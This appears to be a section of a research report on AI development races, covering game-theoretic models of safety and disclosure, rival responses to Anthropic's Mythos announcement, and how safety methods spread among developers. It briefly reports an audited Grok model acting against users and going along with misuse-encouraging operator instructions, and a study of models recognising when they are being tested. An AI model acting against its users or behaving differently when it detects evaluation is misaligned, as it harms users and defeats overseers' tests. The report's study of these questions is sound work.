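Two teams that know they are exactly level show how much this matters. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times that amount, and each extra chance of winning is worth *e* × *s*. The cost is half the amount cut, because the team wins only half the time. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives a safety of 2/(*m* × *e*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *e* = 0.9:

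| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a 0.1 lead in performance | Risk of disaster between level rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Even bitter rivals who know they are level take full precautions when *m* is 2, because cutting corners gains them too little.

Across all pairs of capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publicity makes rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. When each side knows only its own capability, a weak one doesn't learn that it has no real chance, so it keeps taking risks. In their main example, with *e* = 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, publicity is more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own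 capability, so their reply weakens the earlier result without overturning it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, also finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate.

The researchers illustrate the danger to close rivals with the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had known about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower made speed a priority only after the launch. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases are weak evidence for the model because the researchers picked them to illustrate it, and national prestige could explain much of the American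 response to Sputnik.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the race to build a technology such as advanced AI to have low decisiveness when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high decisiveness when the technology is a new version of an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast its remaining work fairly accurately, and it was spending heavily and publishing much less.

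By this reasoning, AI development is decisive to the extent that it consists of running known methods on more hardware. It would become more decisive if AI systems sped up their developers' research, since a small lead could then grow. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, so it is harder to assume that the race is still in the early, uncertain stage in which publicity is safest. But nobody has measured *m* for AI, and a value of 6 has no obvious meaning outside the model.

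In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out that leading laboratories were publishing their capabilities and still investing a good deal in safety, which the original model does not predict. They explain this by the role of luck in research, but fear of regulation or of losing customers could produce the same behaviour.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

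The original model also assumes that only the winner's safety matters. In practice, the loser's system could cause a disaster too, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's.

The race is more dangerous when safety depends on both sides, for two reasons. The first is a moral hazard, which the journal version of the paper calls a public-good effect. Each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions but is slowed just as much by them, so it takes fewer. Suppose both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability or its rival's. Each side then chooses 45% less safety than it would if only the winner's mattered, provided it would have chosen less than full safety in that case. The second reason is that the loser's choices now count, and the loser is usually the less capable side, which tends to cut more corners.

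A careful developer also takes less care when its rival is careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that a disaster matters more to democracies than to autocracies, and found that a democracy chooses less safety when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. The same should hold for companies. A developer that believes a secretive rival does little safety work will expect less benefit from its own precautions, whether or not the belief is true.

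### The falling-behind experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned them more immediately: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if they chose Unsafe.

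From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. On average, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and participants' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

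The 10% group, which the researchers added later, took more risks than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

The result in the paper's title is fragile and comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048). This effect was not statistically significant without an adjustment for the player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that did not separate rounds by the players' previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

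The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the simpler analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were a little over twice as high if the other player had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers describe this as an association because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

The rules of the game may partly explain why players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment without risk. A trailing AI company can still be harmed by its own accidents.

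The experiment applies only loosely to companies. The players risked a few pounds of their own earnings and could not harm anyone else, while a company has regulators, a reputation and many more people involved in its decisions. More importantly for disclosure, every player could always see the rival's progress, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing it makes people more or less careful.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models as players. The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind, and those that recalled the rules well did not always understand the state of the race accurately. These results do not strengthen the case that falling behind generally leads to risk-taking.

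### One open developer and one secretive one

These race models assume that either every developer's capabilities are public or none are. This report asks what happens when one developer publishes and another does not, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future research. But in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), a developer can choose whether to issue a warning, and in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can detect each other's progress and respond over time. What follows is inferred from the simpler models and is not a published result.

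When only one developer publishes, the secretive one knows the size of the gap and the open one does not. In the original model with *e* = 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety of half that capability. Suppose an open developer with a capability of 1 chooses a safety of 0.5, announces both numbers and keeps to them. The risk of disaster then depends on where the secretive developer stands:

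| Secretive developer's capability | Neither publishes | Only the open developer publishes | Both publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (far behind) | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.8 (close behind) | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 1.8 (far ahead) | 10% | 0% | 20% |

A secretive developer that is far behind cannot win even with no precautions, so learning the open developer's position changes nothing. The open developer could take more care without losing, but it does not know that. A secretive developer that is close behind would have chosen a safety level of 0.4 and lost if it had not known the open developer's position. Once it knows, it can win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.3. A secretive developer that is far ahead learns that it can take every precaution and still win.

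The increases and decreases cancel out when averaged over every pairing of capabilities between 0 and 2, so the risk is 33% whether or not the open developer publishes. This average understates the added risk from publishing if the secretive developers that matter most are close followers. The middle row is the most worrying because many companies now trail the leaders by only months. The table also assumes a perfectly decisive race. If luck matters more, a close follower gains less by cutting corners, and the extra risk in that row shrinks.

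Secrecy on one side can also make the other side less careful. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented a dangerous race. An open AI developer that overestimates a secretive rival could rush in the same way, and publishing more about itself would not correct the overestimate.

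A model without any safety choice comes closer to this one-sided situation. *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2021) studies a contest between an incumbent whose talent everyone knows and a newcomer whose talent is known only to itself. The newcomer reveals its talent only when it is exceptional, and the incumbent then saves effort it would have wasted. A secretive AI developer with a commanding lead might likewise benefit from revealing it, while one that is nearly level would probably keep quiet. The open developer would then get news, whether reassuring or alarming, only about rivals it could not catch anyway.

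Disclosing plans can change enmity without revealing anyone's position. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the original model a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise lowers the effective enmity, so the leader can take more care.

In the two-team derivation, the laggard's enmity limits the leader's safety, so a promise by the leader alone should also help. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the risk was 80%. If the leader pledges half its winnings to causes whose funding the laggard considers 40% as bad as a disaster, the laggard expects 0.3*s* from staying behind, instead of nothing. The leader can then raise its safety from 0.2 to about 0.29, and the risk falls to 71%. This works only if the laggard believes that the leader will pay.

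## When a safety warning tells rivals that its sender is ahead

A developer that warns the public about a dangerous ability in its own model also reveals that it has built such a model. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that it has fallen behind and speed up its own research. Ding calls this response "pursuit" in a model of such warnings published in November 2026.

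### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three examples of flaws the model had found, all of which software maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. In the third example, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

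For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about a document but can later prove that it has not changed. It also withheld the model from the general public, giving access and up to $100 million in usage credits to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic was following the custom of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer before the public.

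Rivals still learned a good deal from what Anthropic disclosed. It published benchmark results and a system card, and said that Mythos had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks. It also explained that the model's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding and reasoning. A competitor could conclude that it would get the same result without special security training if it built a better general model, which it was already trying to do.

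Defenders fixed many flaws, though the number is disputed. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. The maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow its reporting.

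In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch, although the company claimed 421 on its dashboard. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities. Neither figure seems to include fixes that partners such as Mozilla made to their own code.

Increased spending may have contributed as much as the model itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 baseline. But the project had also greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos found one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. If attention and funding produced most of the fixes,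 a warning can help defenders a great deal even when its sender is not far ahead.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview that month. OpenAI had already opened its own programme for security professionals to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams on 14 April, a week after the announcement. It also offered the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refuses fewer security requests. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the programme began in February, and the company was preparing for more capable models over the next few months.

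One of those models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, soon came close to Mythos. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that AISI published results for GPT-5.5 within a month. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos.

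Later tests showed a wider gap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the version Glasswing partners used was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. OpenAI had therefore matched an early version of Mythos but still trailed the later one at turning flaws into working attacks.

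Mythos's ability to find flaws was easier to match. By June, some open-source models could find them at a similar level, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). That month, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months.

None of this shows that the warning made OpenAI hurry. AISI finished testing GPT-5.5 within a month of the announcement, so OpenAI was probably far along in building it before 7 April. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was not the only laboratory producing models with such capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations did mention reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI may have sped up, but it seems more likely that the reports were wrong.

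The timing is also unclear because Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about the model roughly two weeks before the announcement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the draft's claim that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Any reaction by OpenAI could have begun then, and OpenAI could have brought GPT-5.5's release forward by a few weeks without leaving any public trace. To detect pursuit, an investigator would have to compare OpenAI's computing and release schedules from before and after the leak. OpenAI's wider access programme is poor evidence of pursuit, since it mainly helps defenders.

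### Ding's model of warning and pursuit

The Mythos announcement mixed a warning with direct news of what the model could do. Ding's model leaves out the direct news, so the rival can only infer the sender's progress from the fact that it issued a warning. The model has four steps:

1. A laboratory tests its AI and privately learns whether it has solid evidence of a dangerous ability. It also knows what it would cost to verify and publish that evidence, and whether its research is advanced. "Advanced" means that it has reached a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up commercially.
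2. If it has evidence, it chooses between a public warning and silence. It cannot warn without evidence, so every warning is true.
3. Defenders respond to a warning by fixing the problem, which lowers the chance of an accident.
4. The rival sees either a warning or silence, and then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. Acceleration raises the chance of an accident that would hurt both laboratories.

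In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects find evidence of danger. Of these, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. A rival that accelerates gains 10 if the other laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. It loses 3 either way, plus another 3 in expected accident losses if the danger is real. After a warning, accelerating is therefore worthwhile only if the sender has at least a 60% chance of being advanced (0.6 × 10 = 3 + 3). The chance is 70%, so the rival accelerates. Without a warning, it would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating, so it keeps to its plan.

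If every laboratory with evidence were equally likely to warn, 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones, and the rival would always accelerate. But an advanced laboratory has a lead to lose. Pursuit costs it 3 in the example, and costs a less advanced laboratory only 1. A laboratory with evidence issues a warning if

*b* > *k* + *K* × *x*

Here *b* is the laboratory's return from warning, *k* is its cost of reporting, *K* is its loss if the rival pursues, and *x* is the chance that the rival does so. *k* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 12. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because their *K* is larger.

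The rival pursues after only some warnings because advanced laboratories are more likely to stay silent when they expect pursuit. Suppose the return from warning is 4. If the rival always pursues, an advanced laboratory warns only if reporting costs less than 1, while a less advanced one warns if it costs less than 3. Only 44% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would do better not to pursue. If the rival never pursues, both kinds of laboratory warn whenever reporting costs less than 4. The advanced share rises back to 70%, and the rival would do better to pursue.

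The two sides' choices are consistent only if the rival pursues after 60.6% of warnings. At that rate, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence and 28% of the others warn. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival has no reason to prefer either response.

Real companies do not decide at random. Ding also works through a version in which acceleration costs some rivals more than others, and the same pattern largely holds. In that version, the pursuit rate can represent the chance that the rival has chips and staff to spare.

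The result holds only if the rival can still catch up. If it couldn't, news of the lead would discourage the rival, much as developers too far behind to win have no reason to cut corners in the earlier race models. OpenAI was only months behind, so Mythos was closer to the case that worries Ding.

### When a warning raises the risk

Defenders' work lowers the chance of an accident, and the rival's haste raises it. Compared with a world in which nobody can issue warnings, the net effect is

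Change in risk = chance of a warning × (*d* × *x* − *σ*)

where *σ* is the reduction from defenders' work and *d* is the increase from pursuit. Ding sets *σ* at 3 percentage points and *d* at 4. When the return from warning is 4, each warning lowers the risk by about 0.6 points on average, because 4 × 0.606 − 3 is about −0.6. Only about 4% of projects produce a warning, so the overall risk falls by just 0.024 points. When the return is 7, the rival pursues after every warning. Each warning then adds a full point, and the overall risk rises by 0.077 points.

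A warning leaves risk unchanged when the pursuit rate *x* equals *σ*/*d*, which is 75% in the example. If the rival's haste were three times as dangerous, *d* would be 12 points and the break-even rate only 25%. At the same 60.6% pursuit rate, each warning would then add about 4.3 points of risk.

However, a well-informed rival would not keep pursuing at that rate. In Ding's example, the rival loses 100 in an accident, so tripling the danger raises its total expected loss from accelerating after a warning from 6 to 14, while the most it could gain is 10. The 25% threshold therefore matters mainly for a rival that underestimates the danger of its own haste or expects other people to bear the damage. A secretive developer that does little safety testing could easily underestimate the danger.

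The return from warning has two parts. One is the benefit to the sender of a lower chance of an accident, worth 0.75 in the example. The other is any outside reward, such as publicity, a subsidy or legal protection. Ding's formulas give these results as the reward grows:

| Outside reward | Total return | Laboratories with evidence that warn | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
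|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 13% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 21% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 26% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward makes everyone safer by prompting laboratories to issue warnings they would otherwise have withheld. A larger one attracts more advanced laboratories, and the rival pursues more often. An observer who checked only whether the warnings were true and what share came from advanced laboratories would miss the extra pursuit, because until the return reaches 6.6, every warning remains true and that share stays at 60%.

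In Ding's model, voluntary warnings lower the risk for all parameter values, provided the laboratory gets no outside reward for warning. A laboratory that warns spends resources on the report and may lose part of its lead, and its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident. It would keep quiet if it expected its rivals' pursuit to cancel that benefit, so its decision to warn is evidence that the warning makes an accident less likely.

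The argument holds only if an accident would also hurt the sender and the sender correctly predicts the rival's reaction. Ding assumes a single industry-wide accident that hurts both laboratories, whether it starts with a flaw that defenders missed or with the rival's haste. But if a warning mainly protects the sender's own customers while the rival's haste endangers people elsewhere, the sender could gain from a warning that raises the total risk.

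The result gives little reassurance about Project Glasswing, because Anthropic had other things to gain. It planned to charge participants for Mythos once their credits ran out, and the announcement brought it a lot of attention. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, called the project "a fantastic PR move". Such rewards do not make a warning harmful, as the second row of the table shows, but they mean that Anthropic's willingness to issue the warning cannot prove that the warning lowered the risk.

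Rivals would learn more from warnings if a law forced laboratories to publish every dangerous finding, because advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent. In the example, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would pursue after every warning. Defenders would hear of every danger, but by Ding's equation the overall risk would still rise by 0.2 points. This result depends on pursuit adding more risk than the defenders' work removes. If *d* were 2 points instead of 4, compulsory warnings would reduce the risk even if the rival always pursued.

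### Warning defenders in private

Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders that the rival cannot see. It reaches fewer of them, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, and the laboratory's return is 3.75 instead of 4. When the laboratory can use either channel, pursuit follows only 8.3% of public warnings, down from 60.6%.

The fall occurs because advanced laboratories can report privately instead. Going public adds 0.25 to their payoff, but being pursued subtracts 3, so they will go public only if the chance of pursuit is at most 0.25/3, or about 8.3%. If the rival pursued more often, every advanced laboratory would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories not worth pursuing, so the rival would stop pursuing them.

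In the new equilibrium, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately. Among laboratories with evidence of danger, the share that tell somebody rises from 18% to 31% for the advanced ones and from 28% to 33% for the others. The total reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.024 to 0.159 points.

Most of this gain comes from safer public warnings, and it depends on the private channel staying private. Anthropic privately warned senior US officials about Mythos before its launch, but the press was reporting those warnings in March, and someone briefed on the coming models had told Axios that a large-scale attack could happen that year. A confidential report that leaks may prompt rivals to try to catch up but still not reach most of the defenders who could have used it.

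### Rivals that doubt the warning

In Ding's model, the rival never doubts that the danger is real, but Altman's remark about marketing suggests a less trusting audience. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines two competing laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

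The paper identifies two obstacles to joint action. Laboratories that fear falling behind demand so much evidence that even a compelling warning doesn't get them to act. A laboratory can also damage trust by selecting evidence that makes the danger look worse, since its rivals may then suspect that anything it shares is exaggerated. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

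Doubt about the danger could turn a helpful warning into a harmful one. Suppose the rival in Ding's example accepts that a warning is a sign of progress but dismisses the hazard as hype. It no longer counts the extra accident cost of 3, so it will accelerate if the sender has at least a 30% chance of being advanced. With a return of 4, that condition holds even if the rival pursues after every warning, because 44% of warnings still come from advanced laboratories. The pursuit rate rises from 60.6% to 100%, and the overall effect changes from a 0.024-point fall in risk to a rise of about 0.027 points. This calculation combines the two models and does not appear in either. A rival that believed the whole warning was invented would have no reason to speed up or to take more care.

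An independent test can make the danger harder to dismiss. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly, but it also confirmed Anthropic's lead. A rival that can verify a warning for itself poses a similar problem, because it is probably close enough to catch up. A secretive developer further behind may be unable to check the evidence and may have more reason to suspect a trick.

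Even a rival that believes the warning may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, a limited AI disaster would do little to reduce the pressure to deploy first, and would speed up the race if each side thought itself safer than its rival. A company that considers itself more responsible than a competitor could likewise treat that competitor's warning as a reason to deploy first.

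### Rivals that are already racing

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to think that announcing milestones on the way to human-level AI would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which he says stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

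The first part of this argument contradicts Ding's assumption that the rival has a slower planned pace from which it can accelerate. If the rival is already working as fast as it can, a warning won't change its pace. Advanced laboratories then have no reason to keep quiet, and only defenders' work changes the risk. With a return of 4, a third of all laboratories with evidence would issue a warning, and the overall risk would fall by 0.2 points, about eight times as much as in Ding's example. The second part is that the rival can learn about the sender's progress without a warning, which affects the calculation in much the same way.

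Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for the best-funded companies, which already use nearly all the chips they can get, and for states with good intelligence services. It is weaker for a developer whose government or investors have not yet committed to the race. Like the launch of Sputnik, a public warning could persuade a government to fund a race that its spies had already reported.

A company already working at full capacity can also redirect its efforts. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they then set a new internal model to work on all the problems still open. After early success with a related question, they moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the standard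 equations of fluid motion can break down. About 88 hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations can break down.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Altman said that, after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, the company "were curious if ours could do it too". This is unusually direct evidence that news of a rival's progress can change what a leading developer does within days. It is weaker evidence of pursuit in Ding's sense, because testing a model on mathematics need not have sped up the training of the next one. OpenAI also had its own reason to try, since its new model had just made a large jump in performance and it was testing that model on mathematics. A warning about hacking or biological weapons could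 similarly redirect a developer towards a much more dangerous target.

The rumour was also wrong. It concerned work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a different problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. Their silence had not kept OpenAI from reacting, and an accurate announcement might have given it less reason to hurry than the rumour did.

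## What published safety methods do in the hands of developers who publish nothing

A published safety method gives rivals a way to reduce a danger, whereas a public warning only informs them of it. A secretive developer can copy the method without funding the research, which makes taking care less expensive. Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques for the world in general, provided it revealed little else.

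There is a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that both sides wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

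Safety methods that slow development less also weaken the temptation to cut corners, because skipping them saves less time. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lead of 0.2 between bitter rivals gave an 80% risk of disaster. Suppose an open developer invents a method that halves how much safety slows development. If a secretive developer leads by 0.2 and doesn't have the method, the risk is still 80%. With the method, it can take twice as many precautions without losing the race, and the risk falls to 60%.

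But if the secretive developer is behind, the risk is 60% whether or not the open one publishes, because only the winner's safety affects the risk in that model and the open developer already has the method. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, but the original analysis does not cover this case. If the loser can also cause a disaster, publishing should help whether the secretive developer is ahead or behind.

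### What secretive developers have adopted

The clearest record of adoption comes from xAI. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). By April 2026 it was describing its safety work in some detail, and much of that work came from competitors.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse harmful requests in two stages. The model first learns from examples that reason about the company's refusal policy, a technique xAI calls "similar in spirit" to OpenAI's published method of deliberative alignment. Reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests then sharpens the boundary. To look for bad behaviour, xAI built an auditing tool on Petri 2.0, which Anthropic had released. The tool expands handwritten scenarios into detailed situations that put the model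 under pressure to misbehave. xAI also used Anthropic's test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and OpenAI's test for manipulation.

In the audit, the model acted against its users in 14% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 22% for Grok 4.1. But when the operator's standing instructions encouraged misuse, the model went along with it 32% of the time, up from 20%, which xAI attributed to its being better at following such instructions. The borrowed tool therefore exposed a real problem. The borrowed training's effect on safety is harder to judge, because xAI did not report results for a version of the model without it.

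Adopting a test is much easier than acting on its results. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that tied a failed threshold to a release decision. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, gives its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. Its contents page lists several published safety tests but no alignment audit. xAI may still run such audits without reporting them.

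Safety frameworks have spread more widely. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from less prominent developers, such as Naver and G42. An Oxford analysis found that the frameworks increasingly share a structure but generally don't refer to the established literature on risk management, which suggests the companies borrowed mostly from one another.

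Copying was only one cause, since more than a dozen developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that over half of the frameworks were announced in 2025, and it cites research showing that companies have not consistently kept earlier voluntary commitments. DeepSeek and three other companies still had no framework by June 2026, despite having plenty of examples to copy.

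All this evidence comes from companies that disclosed at least a little about their work. A developer that published nothing would leave no public record of what it had copied.

### Methods that also make models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety research that also improved products. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will like. The trained model is more likely to do what people want, which makes it both safer and easier to sell.

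Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and still defends that work. He argues that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had a basic solution working, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components. He also thinks somebody else would have developed RLHF eventually. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

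Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the harm was far greater. He credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, which he says set off a race between Google and Microsoft and advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replies that ordinary training on good dialogues would have produced much the same chatbot. He thinks ChatGPT had such an impact because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

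The two men disagree mainly about what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can observe. But we can calculate how large a side effect would cancel a safety benefit. Suppose a secretive developer has a 0.4 chance of reaching a dangerous capability and, if it does, a 0.10 chance of an accident, for an overall risk of 0.04. If a published method lowers the chance of an accident to 0.08, it would have to raise the chance of reaching the capability to 0.5 to bring the overall risk back to 0.04. A few days' acceleration would not raise it nearly that much, but a new race between large companies might, and the race could also make them less careful.

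A secretive developer has a commercial reason to copy a safety method that improves its product, but little reason to copy one that only slows it down. The safety methods most likely to reach careless developers are therefore often the ones that also help them compete.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, raises a similar concern, because an engineer who finds the cause of a model's mistakes may be able to build a better model. Some current critics ask whether interpretability makes anyone safer. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute questioned companies' reliance on it because "detection is not prevention".

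Interpretability can still reveal things that ordinary tests miss. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can tell a test from real use. Rewording the material could push the accuracy of a model's own answers below chance, but its internal signals still distinguished the two almost perfectly. Altering those signals changed the model's behaviour on three other tasks. Careful developers could use this technique to check whether a good test result is genuine, but perhaps careless ones could use it to produce good results, although the study did not try this.

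### Tests that flatter the model

A developer can score well on some safety tests just by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined chat models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of capability, then calculated how closely each safety test tracked it. In this selection of their results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
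|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer stereotypes | 29% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists people's attempts to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they studied rose closely with capability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on some other tests, so a developer cannot pass those just by scaling up. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed.

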